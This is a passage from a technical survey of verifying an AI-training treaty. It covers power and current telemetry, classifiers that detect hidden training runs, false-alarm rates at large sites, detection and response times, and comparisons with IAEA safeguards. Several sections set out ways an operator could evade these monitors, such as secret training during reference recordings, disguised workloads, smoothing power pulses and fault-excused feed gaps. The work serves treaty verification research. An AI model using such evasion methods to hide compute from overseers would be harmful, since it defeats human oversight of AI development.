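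Recordings of permitted work are also vulnerable, because someone has to make them on the operator's own chips. Kimpson distinguishes failures that inspectors would notice from those they would not. When the reference recordings covered only the generation of answers, the monitor raised an alarm almost constantly while the chip was idle, so inspectors would have known something was wrong. When Kimpson used idle recordings to set the threshold but still left them out of the model, the threshold rose so high that the monitor missed all the hidden training. It also raised no false alarms, so inspectors would have thought it was working.

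An operator could cause the silent kind of failure deliberately by secretly running some training during the recording session. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of permitted work raised the threshold enough that the monitor missed one type of hidden run. Inspectors can check a monitor by openly running a training job and seeing whether the monitor flags it. This check exposed the monitor with the misused idle recordings, which flagged only 0.17% of the training windows. It would not have exposed the deliberate sabotage, because the sabotaged monitor still flagged undisguised training and missed only the disguised kind. The inspectorate would therefore need to supervise the original recording closely.

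Connections also fail, sometimes by accident. A recorder that keeps running can send its stored readings once the link returns, but if the recorder itself stops, the gap in the data is permanent. On 100,000 H100s, the 280,000 chip-hours of a prohibited run take less than three hours, so a gap of one afternoon could hide the entire run.

Faults are common enough that a cheat could easily blame one for a deliberate gap in the feed. Cankaya and colleagues use Meta's training of its Llama 3 model to estimate one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 chip-hours, which would mean about 48 a day at this site. A treaty would have to specify in advance what happens when the feed stops without explanation. For example, the operator might have to shut down the affected chips until an inspector arrives.

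The instrument may give false readings if one side tampered with its design, its manufacture or its key. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey by Ilhan and colleagues (2026), who concluded that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. The flaws they describe also can't be fixed once the chip is in use.

The edge device therefore avoids any processor that both sides would have to trust. Each side supplies some of the components and watches the other's through optical splitters, simple parts that copy the light in one fibre into a second. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs, so neither can choose them. The operator can also confirm that only hashes reach the inspectorate. The design is elegant on paper, but nobody has built it yet.

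### Inspectors on site, or chips switched off

Scher and colleagues expect chip owners to get around current remote monitoring, so their draft keeps inspectors on site and has operators switch the chips off if inspectors can't provide enough assurance. They add that a chip owner could defeat some future mechanisms just by refusing to update the chip's software. Inspectors or other approved methods must then keep confirming that switched-off chips stay off. This is much easier than checking what running chips are doing, since a chip without power can't train anything and a simple meter or an unplugged cable is good evidence that it has none.

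Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that on-chip mechanisms that could withstand secret cheating by a state would take two to five years to develop. Weaker versions might be ready within months. A year later, they had seen no significant progress and still used the same figures. They hope that fitting new mechanisms to existing chips would take only one to two years if inspectors were already tracking those chips.

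The experiments of 2026 have made it more plausible that inspectors could interpret power and current readings, but they have not overturned this judgement, because they assume that nobody interferes with the instrument, which MIRI doubts. Baker and colleagues also think that operators could probably get round both on-chip and external monitoring until researchers make substantial progress. They say the unfinished work includes developing suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures for servers, and small computing clusters that both sides can trust.

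Specialists at a May 2026 meeting organised by the research group FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety took a similar view. The meeting summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), reports that many of the methods they discussed are not ready for use at scale. It says that signed statements from chips in an adversary's own data centre are likely to be insufficient by themselves against a state, and that outside measurements are harder to manipulate in some ways. Participants also discussed publishing sensor designs so that an operator could confirm that the sensors send out no more than the treaty allows.

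Engineers have started to build some of the parts. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes a pilot on a rack of H200s in which the company records a model's inputs and outputs with network taps, then recomputes the outputs to check them. Amodo is also working on hashing network traffic, analysing power use and wiping chips' memory. Wiping matters because a chip whose memory is provably empty can't be storing a half-trained model. Amodo also hosted the H200 that Kimpson tested.

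Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted instruments to racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster so that a government-funded team can try to defeat them. Amodo reports that this team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures. This kind of evidence is needed to answer MIRI's objection, because most of the laboratory work has tested whether a detector recognises training, not whether a determined owner can break the box around it.

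Both pilots are tiny compared with a site of 100,000 chips. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, published on 1 December, that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. On that view, better instruments would allow the data centres to switch back on.

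## What power and current measurements have detected in tests

In 2026 researchers tested whether power and current readings can reveal AI training, including training they had disguised. Their detectors caught most of it, but the researchers measured at most eight chips at a time, far fewer than a large site contains.

### Learning what permitted work looks like

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 chip. The chip ran a language model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. Some recordings covered work the operator had declared, and the rest covered training, disguised training and programs unrelated to AI.

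Kimpson fitted the detector to 57 minutes of declared work. It is a one-class model, meaning it learns only from permitted examples. The model splits the five-second windows at random into smaller and smaller groups, using the numbers that describe each one. A new window that is unlike the others takes fewer splits to separate from them, which gives it a higher score. A score above the threshold counts as suspicious.

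The model flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows, including those from five types of disguised training. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor on a day of recordings, where it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, which lasted between five seconds and four minutes. The median delay from the start of training to the alarm was 3.0 seconds, excluding 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on.

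The monitor raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for all but 28.5 minutes of that time, including when the alarm came. The monitor raised no alarms while the chip was generating answers, but 28.5 minutes is so short a test that the result is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 false alarms an hour. The test day also included no declared prompt reading, the stage at which a model processes a user's question before answering.

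Scores for declared and undeclared work were close and overlapped slightly. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and undeclared ones between 0.66 and 0.71. The threshold was 0.629, but Kimpson calculated that a different sample of calibration recordings could have put it between 0.545 and 0.641. The undeclared run that came closest to passing as declared work never scored below 0.658.

The monitor was also in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which inspectors must investigate but which may have an innocent explanation.

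### Dependence on honest recordings

Gaps in the reference, meaning the recordings of permitted work, can cause constant alarms. Secret training during the recording session can make the monitor miss later training without any warning. When secret training made up only 7% of the recordings the model learned from, the model flagged no part of a later run of the same kind.

Even an honest reference can be too narrow. Kimpson built one from about four minutes of answer generation on a single day, and it wrongly flagged 29% of answer generation on other days, compared with 0.6% for the full reference, which came from several sessions. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference, the model flagged all prompt reading.

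These requirements could become expensive. A commercial data centre may serve many models to customers whose demands change by the hour, and inspectors would have to supervise a recording of each type of work. Kimpson tested one model and did not measure how the cost grows with the number of declared workloads.

Nuclear warhead inspections face a similar problem. One proposed method is to measure a warhead that everyone accepts as real, called the template, and compare others with it. The hard part is proving that the template is real.

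### Teaching a detector to recognise training

The alternative is to train a classifier on labelled examples of training and inference. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp recorded an H200 while it ran 25 non-AI programs and 17 openly available models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Their classifier sorted five-second recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen.

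Training stood out from inference mainly because only training includes a step in which the chip updates the model's parameters. Memory speed limits this step, so the chip draws less current during it than during the main calculation.

The researchers then tested four types of disguise, which slowed training by 28% to 69% in the cases they measured. When trained on three of the types, the classifier caught at least 99% of the fourth in three of the four combinations, and 48% to 88% in the other, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checked for the dip during parameter updates raised that to at least 98%.

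The classifier also needed far less data than the researchers collected. Its accuracy fell only to about 95% when it used one reading in every 256. For 100,000 chips, that would cut the raw data from 173 petabytes a day to about 0.7 petabytes.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the chips' own counters instead of a probe. They collected 1,404 runs from nine NVIDIA chip models, from a laptop chip to data-centre servers with eight chips. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. When they trained it on eight of the chip models and tested it on the ninth, its accuracy was above 99% whichever model they left out.

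Researchers tried 20 ways of disguising training over five rounds, improving the classifier after each round. The classifier averaged about 92% accuracy on types of disguise it had not yet seen. Its accuracy was 43% on the hardest type, whose designer had been able to study an earlier version of the classifier. Disguised training on several chips was much easier to catch, with detection of at least 99.6%, because chips that train together have to exchange data, which leaves further traces. This is encouraging for a treaty, since a run of 10^24 FLOP needs many chips to finish in a reasonable time.

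The broadest of these tests therefore used the signal easiest to forge. Both studies of current probes, whose readings are harder to forge, used one H200. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) looks for signals that would still be usable if neither the chip nor its host computer could be trusted. The time that calculations and memory accesses take can show that a chip is busy, but this is weaker evidence than a reading that distinguishes training from inference.

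Classifiers can also fail when the permitted work changes. Kimpson rebuilt two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published data and applied them to new recordings from the same type of chip. The classifier trained on examples of disguised training caught all three hidden training runs, but also labelled all of the declared prompt reading as training. The one trained without such examples mislabelled only 2.4% of the prompt reading, but missed one of the hidden runs. Differences in the recording equipment may partly explain these results. Still, an inspectorate using either classifier could not have known in advance which mistake it would make.

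### Finding a training run with a site meter

The evidence for site meters comes from power data simulated by Kimpson and colleagues, in which small training jobs always ran in the background. They took the training half of their power model from research on power-grid stability. In that half, power falls by about 30% each time the chips pause to exchange results, which happens 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. They had to design the inference half themselves and did not check it against measurements.

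The repeating power pattern of training is hard to follow because it speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links become congested. A method adapted from sonar and gravitational-wave searches cuts five minutes of power data into overlapping 16-second frames and measures the strength of each frequency in each frame. It then finds the path through the frames that stays on strong frequencies without large jumps in frequency. Inference also produces strong frequencies by chance, but they don't form a steady path.

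With the alarm threshold set to flag 1% of permitted windows, this tracker detected at least 96% of undisguised runs. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% when the beat was steady and 23% when it wandered moderately.

The researchers also tested eight types of disguise at 46 settings, and the tracker detected at least 95% of the runs at 43 of them. A variant they developed later hid training in 73% of the five-minute windows, but a small model trained that way needed 93% more computing to reach the same quality.

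To test for false alarms, the researchers ran more elaborate classifiers on five simulated loads that had similar power cycles but were not training, including a periodic non-AI program and a chip's own power controller. Every classifier flagged each load as training at least 97% of the time. A better detector would not solve this, because no meter can distinguish two loads that produce the same power data.

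Operators also have a legitimate reason to remove the power pulses that training produces. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power drops by about 80% almost instantly when it pauses to communicate. When tens of thousands of chips do this together, they can destabilise the electricity grid. *EasyRider* proposes a power supply for each rack that spreads these swings over 30 seconds or more. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a program that keeps the chips busy during the pauses, and reports that it completely removed the training pulses from a very large cluster's power use.

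A treaty could require the meter to sit between the smoothing equipment and the chips, as Kimpson and colleagues suggest for energy storage. That wouldn't help against smoothing software, which runs on the chips. In the simulations, the tracker could still find runs whose power dips had been filled in, so a faint periodic signal may remain in practice, but only measurements at a real site would settle this.

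### How much computing a power reading can rule out

Treaty limits also depend on the amount of computing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), by the same three researchers, reports a less favourable result, that a power meter alone constrains estimates of that amount only weakly.

The energy needed for one operation on an A100, an older NVIDIA chip, ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format and partly on the data. The same power reading can therefore come from a few operations that use a lot of energy or many that use little. Even if inspectors confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the energy per operation can still range from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

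The researchers calculated how much hidden work could escape notice, as a share of everything the chip could do in the declared format. The hidden work must fit within both the energy that honest work could plausibly have used and the time that the declared work leaves free, so the smaller of these two limits sets the maximum.

In the worst case, declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. The unexplained energy per declared operation is 1.09 picojoules, and the least energy a hidden operation can use is 0.51 picojoules, so each declared operation could mask about 2.14 hidden ones. Uncertainty about the chip's idle power allows additional hidden work equal to 0.26 of its capacity. The energy limit on hidden work is then 0.42 × 2.14 + 0.26 = 1.16 times the chip's normal capacity. The remaining 58% of the time also allows 1.16, because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones.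 The hidden work could therefore exceed the chip's normal capacity without making the meter reading look wrong.

This ceiling errs in the cheater's favor, because the researchers measured the lowest-energy operations on zeros, which compute nothing useful. They also ran a real test, in which a chip did extra work equal to 41% of its capacity while using no more energy than an honest run.

Extra checks bring the ceiling down to 5.9%, but inspectors would have to rerun the declared work on their own hardware, know the chip's clock speed, and assume that the hidden work resembles one of two AI calculations that the researchers measured. No deployable method exists for checking the clock speed. If inspectors don't know it, rerunning the work leaves the ceiling at about 100%.

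If these shares also held for H100s, a cluster of 1,024 could hide 41% of the roughly 8 × 10^24 operations it could perform in 90 days, enough for three prohibited training runs. At 5.9%, it could hide less than half of one run, but a cluster of 100,000 could hide about 46. Because the uncertainty is a share of capacity, an energy total becomes less useful as sites get bigger.

### From one false alarm to 11,000 an hour

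At Kimpson's rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips monitored separately would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour. If each took a reviewer ten minutes, about 1,900 reviewers would have to be working at any time. That rate is based on a single false alarm, which is compatible with anything from about 300 to 63,000 an hour across the 100,000 chips. Chips that are mostly busy might also behave differently from the one tested, which was mostly idle.

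Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when few chips are breaking the rules. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of permitted ones. If 1,000 of 100,000 chips were secretly used for training, it would flag 989 of them along with about 3,000 chips doing permitted work, so about three out of four flags would be wrong.

The table shows how much ignoring isolated alarms would help, using Kimpson's rate and assuming that false alarms on different chips are independent. In the last row, each chip is in a false-alarm state 0.1% of the time, the top of the range Kimpson estimated for an idle chip.

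| What counts as an alarm | False alarms per hour at the site | Delay before a real run counts |
|---|---|---|
| Any alarm on any chip | 11,000 | Seconds |
| Alarms on one chip in 3 consecutive hours | 120 | 2 to 3 hours |
| Alarms on one chip in 5 consecutive hours | 1.4 | 4 to 5 hours |
| At least 10 chips in a group of 1,000 in alarm at once | 0.04 (about one a day) | Seconds |

Waiting for repeated alarms takes hours, but comparing chips takes almost no time. In a group of 1,000 chips, about one would be giving a false alarm at any moment, so ten at once would be very unusual. A real training run would trigger alarms on nearly every chip it used. A rule requiring ten simultaneous alarms in a group would miss a run on nine chips, but such a run would need about three and a half years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The rule would also miss a larger run that used a few chips in each of many groups,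 so the inspectorate would need a second count for the whole site.

The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that errors on different chips are independent, since new software or a new type of permitted work could affect all 1,000 chips at once. Readings can also drift when the declared work stays the same. For example, Kimpson's model flagged 0.1% of idle windows one day and 9% the next. Comparing chips removes random errors but not shared ones, and it is hard to say how many shared errors a working data centre would produce.

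*Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams* (2016) describes the statistical aim of monitoring many data streams at once as detecting a change as quickly as possible while limiting false alarms across the whole system. According to *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025), it is harder to identify which streams have changed than to establish that some have. Tests that combine the streams usually raise the alarm sooner, especially when many streams change. An inspectorate would therefore probably learn that something was wrong at a site before it knew which chips to examine.

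Pooling over time also helps a site meter. If Kimpson and colleagues' tracker judged each five-minute window separately at a 1% false alarm rate, it would raise about three false alarms a day at every site, because a day has 288 windows. They instead combined the windows into a running score. Each new window multiplies the score by 1/(2√*p*), where *p* is the fraction of permitted windows that look at least as suspicious. A window more suspicious than 99% of permitted ones multiplies the score by 5, and a typical one multiplies it by about 0.7. The alarm sounds when the score passes 1,000. One window can multiply the score by at most 35, so an alarm takes at least two windows, or ten minutes.

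This rule reduced false alarms to 3 in 2,000 simulated days. The researchers tested it against the two disguises that had worked best in single windows. It caught 68% of the runs using one disguise within an hour and all of them within six hours. It caught 44% of the runs using the other within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Most of the remaining 13% would have gone undetected however long monitoring continued, because their windows looked too much like permitted work for the score to grow.

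### Conditions that nobody has tested

Rahman and Tajdari's eight-chip servers were the largest systems measured in these studies. A site with 100,000 chips has 12,500 times as many, and its servers communicate over a different kind of network. Kimpson and colleagues explain that facility-scale power measurements are proprietary, so they couldn't compare their simulation with a real site. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) also describes data on AI power use as limited. It adds GPU power recordings labelled by job type, but these don't show what a meter on a site's main cable would record.

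All the chips tested came from NVIDIA. Google, Amazon and Huawei make AI chips with different designs, and a treaty between the United States and China would have to cover those chips too. The current-probe recordings are also short. Kimpson's recordings of answer generation came from four days, but a treaty monitor would have to stay reliable for years while software changes and equipment ages.

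No state tried to defeat any of these detectors, and Kimpson did not adapt the disguises to the detector. Scher and Thiergart assume an opponent with the resources of a state, who can run any code to imitate permitted activity. In the test closest to that assumption so far, Rahman and Tajdari let the person designing the disguise study the classifier. The detection rate fell to 43% for the hardest type.

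Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real training on many chips with an external meter, but they do not yet have the hardware.

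## Detection time compared with the length of a training run

In Kimpson's laboratory test, the monitor took a median of three seconds to flag hidden training. The benefit of that speed to an inspectorate depends on how long a prohibited run takes and how quickly governments can respond to an alarm. A report every few months may be soon enough for a run that takes a year, but even an instant alarm may come too late to stop one that takes an afternoon.

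### Adding up the delay

Detection time is the time from the start of a violation until the inspectorate has grounds to act. The MIRI draft requires advance notice of any run above 10^22 FLOP, so a secret run above that threshold breaks the agreement as soon as it starts.

With periodic declarations, the inspectorate must first wait for the reporting period to end, which can take up to the full length of the period, *T*. The state then takes time *L* to file its report, and the inspectorate takes time *R* to review it. The longest possible delay from the start of a run is *T* + *L* + *R*. If runs start on random dates, the average wait for the period to end is *T*/2, so the average delay is *T*/2 + *L* + *R*.

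Suppose states report every 90 days and file within 30 days, as they do for nuclear material, and the inspectorate takes another 30 days to review each report. The average detection time is 45 + 30 + 30 = 105 days, and the longest is 150. With annual reports, a 90-day filing deadline like the one for chemical plants, and the same 30-day review, the average is about 303 days and the longest is 485.

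For a deliberate violation, the longest delay is the more realistic figure, because the operator knows the filing calendar and can start the run on the first day of a new period.

These figures also assume that the declaration is truthful or that other evidence contradicts it. If the operator lies and the inspectorate has a probability *p* of catching the lie in each period, the average delay grows by *T*(1 − *p*)/*p*, as long as the operator keeps breaking the rules. The IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary gives two standard detection probabilities for planning checks of nuclear accounts, 90% for "high" and 20% for "low". With quarterly declarations, a 90% chance would add 10 days to the average delay, and a 20% chance would add 360 days.

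Detection is much less likely on a cluster of 100,000 H100s, where 20 reruns have less than a 3% chance of exposing a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP. An operator that completed one such run every quarter would go undetected for almost ten years on average.

With telemetry, detection time is the length of the measuring window plus the time needed to confirm the alarm and have a person review it. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a site meter that analyses power data in five-minute windows caught most disguised runs within six hours. If a reviewer then takes a day to check other sensors and question the operator, detection takes about 30 hours.

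A faster sensor would hardly help in this example. Replacing the site meter with chip probes that raise an alarm in three seconds would save six hours, but the inspectorate would still wait a day for the reviewer. Telemetry can also miss a workload disguised in a way the detector can't recognise, just as a false declaration can go undetected.

### How long training takes

The length of a run is its total FLOP divided by the number of operations the chips perform per second. If the chips use 8-bit arithmetic and run at half speed, as Scher and colleagues assume, one H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second. The table gives run lengths for 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, and for two much larger runs.

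| Chips (H100-equivalents) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days |

Companies have usually trained their largest models for much longer than a few hours. Epoch AI has collected run lengths for notable models since 2010:

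| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Days of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 15 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 |

Even the longest of these runs would have ended before the inspectorate finished reviewing an average quarterly report, at 105 days. Between GPT-4 and Grok 3, training compute grew about 17-fold while run length barely changed, because developers used more and faster chips.

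Epoch AI estimates that training time for the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects growth to slow once runs reach about nine months, because a developer that waited could use better chips and algorithms. If past trends continued, the largest runs would reach that length around May 2027, though the estimate ranges from August 2025 to September 2029. Quarterly reports would usually reveal a nine-month run before it finished, but annual reports usually would not.

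Past training times are a poor guide to how long a violation would take, because developers trained for three months to get the largest model they could from their chips. A run of 10^24 FLOP is a small job for a modern data centre. According to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could already perform 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month in December 2025. At that rate, GPT-4's training run would take 1.3 days instead of the original 95, and a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about an hour and a half.

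The largest runs are also still growing. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it lists is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but companies often keep these figures secret, so larger runs may already have taken place. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), which opened in September 2025, asked forecasters whether anyone would reach 10^27 FLOP before June 2027.

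### The IAEA's timeliness goals

The IAEA also has to decide how quickly its inspectors need to detect a violation. It starts from the conversion time, an estimate of how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a nuclear weapon. The estimate assumes that the state has already built the necessary facilities, tested the process with substitute materials, and made and tested the weapon's non-nuclear parts.

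The IAEA's 2022 glossary gives the conversion times below. Its 2001 glossary gives the corresponding goals for detecting a sudden diversion, which is the removal of about one weapon's worth of material in a single step.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unirradiated compounds and mixtures of these | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
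| The same materials in spent reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

These goals determine how often inspectors visit. The 2001 glossary allows longer goals in states where the IAEA has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material. The 2022 edition also describes targets that inspectors set for each state, such as a required probability of detecting a diversion within a certain period.

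Critics have questioned whether the goals are fast enough. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, considers 7–10 days a reasonable estimate of the time needed to turn metal into weapon parts. By his reconstruction, Los Alamos took at most nine days to make the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb. He is puzzled that the goal is a month, since a state could finish its weapon parts before inspectors were due. He adds that limited resources and resistance from member states keep inspections less frequent than the goals require.

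Cochran also argues that even if inspectors detected a diversion on time, a month would not be enough for diplomatic pressure to stop the weapon. IAEA staff would have to report to the agency's governing board, which would then have to report to the UN Security Council. A detection goal is useful only if it leaves time for a response, and the IAEA's goals do not include that time.

An inspectorate could adapt part of the IAEA's approach by setting a detection-time goal for each cluster, based on how quickly its chips could reach the training compute limit if they did nothing else. For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, that would be 117 days for 100 chips, 12 days for 1,000 and 2.8 hours for 100,000. As with nuclear material, the calculation would assume that the operator had already prepared everything else, including the code and the data. A small cluster could then report quarterly, while a large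 one would need continuous monitoring.

The comparison with nuclear safeguards is weaker once a training run has finished. A state that has diverted plutonium still has to make it into a weapon, and other states can demand the metal back. A finished AI model is a file, and Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, warns that anyone can copy a model's parameters undetectably and run the copies on consumer chips. Inspectors may therefore have no later step to interrupt.

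Stopping a run early does not undo it, because an operator whose chips lose power 60% of the way through could resume from a saved copy elsewhere. An inspectorate would have to find and secure the saved copies as well as stop the chips. It could set its alarm well below the legal limit to give itself more time. Exceeding the limit slightly might matter less, because models improve slowly as developers add computing power. Shavit suggests that failing to catch a run of less than twice the limit may have limited consequences.

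Late detection could still deter a state that expects sanctions, and it could warn rivals about a new model before its owner has gained much from it. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement in which the United States and China both keep developing AI but declare their large training runs in advance, so that neither is taken by surprise. Under it, the inspectorate would need to detect a secret run while the other side could still respond, and that deadline might fall weeks or months after the run ended. Daley cautions that detection this late would not satisfy a state that expects a large lead to become permanent.

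How much delay to accept is ultimately a political decision. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which would have needed the inspections.

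### The time governments take to respond

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* allows 36 hours for acknowledging a concern and five days for an explanation, or 6.5 days in total if they run one after the other. The council then has to vote on a challenge inspection, with at least ten of its 15 members present, before the 24 hours for opening the site begin.

The council can also order an inspection based on the agency's own analysis, without waiting for an explanation. In either case, the draft sets no deadline for the council to take up the request. Both states involved must also approve the inspectors. The agency would keep lists of approved inspectors, but a state could still cause delays by objecting to names on them.

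Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives states ten days to respond to a request for clarification. They halved this limit because digital developments spread quickly, and they say even five days may be too long. They want rulings to come fast enough that states will wait for them before acting on their own. Under both versions of the draft, such action could include sabotaging computers, seizing chips or, as a last resort, attacking a data centre.

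Their version requires consensus instead of a majority, so the United States or China, the council's first two members, could block an inspection of its own data centres. The other country could still investigate with the monitoring data and its own intelligence services, but it would have no right to enter the site.

The next table adds the response time to the detection time. It assumes the council votes within a day and a live feed takes 30 hours to produce a reviewed alarm. For monthly declarations, it allows ten days for filing and ten for review. The declaration figures assume that the operator starts the run on the first day of a period, that the report exposes it, and that the council acts without waiting for an explanation. The last two columns give the largest cluster, in H100-equivalents, that inspectors could enter before the run finished.

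| Source of the warning | Days until inspectors enter | Largest cluster, 10^24 FLOP | Largest cluster, 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live feed, immediate vote | 3.25 | 3,600 | 360,000 |
| Live feed, explanation first | 9.75 | 1,200 | 120,000 |
| Monthly declaration | 52 | 225 | 22,500 |
| Quarterly declaration | 152 | 77 | 7,700 |
| Annual declaration | 487 | 24 | 2,400 |

With quarterly declarations, the vote and the 24 hours for access take 2 of the 152 days, so speeding them up would make almost no difference. With a live feed, the political steps take 2 of 3.25 days, or 8.5 of 9.75 if the council waits for an explanation. In the slower case, replacing the site meter with a three-second probe would save about six hours. Once a site has a live feed, the inspectorate would gain more from agreeing on a faster procedure than from buying a better sensor.

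At a site with 100,000 chips, a training run would reach a limit of 10^24 FLOP in 2.8 hours. No council of governments is likely to meet, vote and send inspectors in that time, so neither continuous telemetry nor periodic declarations would be enough. The response would have to follow a rule that states had agreed in advance.

Both versions of the draft contain the beginnings of such a rule, a requirement to switch off chips that inspectors cannot verify. The text does not require a council vote first, but it does not specify whether one unexplained alarm would be enough. Suppose the site meter raised an alarm after ten minutes and a reviewer on duty confirmed it within an hour. The operator would have completed about 40% of the run, and the inspectorate would have a little over an hour and a half to get the power cut. Scher and colleagues also list the option of letting the council disable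 chips remotely, but nobody has yet built a version secure enough for a treaty.

Automatic shutdowns would make false alarms much more disruptive. A reviewer can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, but switching off 100,000 chips interrupts every customer at the site. States would probably accept an automatic rule only if false alarms were very rare, which would require a less sensitive detector or more time for confirmation.

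Both versions of the draft would also let the inspectorate make training slower or harder by limiting the speed of the connections between chips or the rate at which chips calculate. Operators could then run existing models but not train large new ones. If a cap on connection speed made a run on 100,000 chips take 100 times as long, it would last 12 days instead of 2.8 hours, which would give inspectors time to act. They would then need to check the cables and settings, which change less often than the computing jobs.

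Scher and colleagues define "breakout time" as the interval between starting an attempt to build superintelligence and succeeding. They estimate that it might extend to a decade or more if states destroyed their AI chips and the factories that make them. They chose instead to keep the chips because existing AI is useful and because they think states can track and monitor the hardware. Keeping the chips makes their plan depend on quick detection and response.

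### Limits that take months to reach

The case for live feeds is much weaker if the limit is high relative to the size of the cluster. A run of 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 H100s takes 117 days. If a monthly declaration exposed the run, inspectors would enter the site by day 52, when the run was less than half finished. If the council waited for an explanation first, inspectors would enter by day 59.

Surprise visits would protect against false declarations. Suppose inspectors arrive at random times, once every 30 days on average, and always recognise a prohibited run that is under way. The chance that no visit falls within a run of *D* days is *e*^(−*D*/30), which is 2% for a run of 117 days, 68% for one of 12 days and 99.6% for one of 2.8 hours. Monthly visits would catch almost every run of several months without any data leaving the country between visits. They would need their own legal basis,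 because both versions of the draft limit challenge inspections to 20 a year in each state, fewer than the 24 needed to visit two sites monthly.

Shavit describes a way to make occasional inspections more effective. At random times, about once every ten days, each chip would save a fingerprint of the model it holds in memory. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips and ask the operator to show which training run produced each fingerprint. A violation would leave evidence on many chips, so inspectors would not have to be present during it. They would also check the chips for signs of tampering, which Shavit thinks would be very hard to hide.

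The design aims for a 90% chance of catching a large run within 30 days of its end. For an operator with 100,000 H100s, inspectors would have to check about 770 chips a year to catch runs of around 10^25 FLOP, but only 60 to catch runs of around 10^26. Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors could monitor 10 million chips worldwide for runs of 10^25 FLOP, assuming each chip is three times as fast as an H100. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

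The number of chips to check is inversely proportional to the limit, so a limit of 10^24 FLOP would require an estimated 2,300 inspectors, roughly eight times as many as the IAEA has. The design also detects a run only after it has finished, when the operator may already have copied the model. To catch a run in progress, Shavit would have inspectors look for runs at a fraction of the limit and check chips continually. That could work for a run lasting several months, but not a few hours. The chips would also need secure logging software, which many existing ones may not support.

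A compute limit that takes months to reach today may soon take days. At the rate Lee gives for the Atlanta site, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take about two months. Lee expected the Colossus 2 site to have more than double that capacity by the end of 2026, which would cut the run to a month or less. He expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027, enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in about six days. Monthly reports and visits would catch almost every such run in Atlanta but miss most of them in Wisconsin.

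States could shorten the reporting period as sites grew, or limit how many chips an operator may connect. The version by Scher and colleagues would also let the council cap the world's annual production of AI chips, so that no state could build up enough spare capacity to finish a prohibited run before others could react.

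## Remote monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency

The IAEA has sent data from unattended instruments at nuclear sites to its headquarters in Vienna since 1998. It still relies on accounting reports from states and visits by inspectors, so its experience helps show what a data feed can add to declarations. Wars and governments have interrupted several of its feeds.

### Continuity of knowledge

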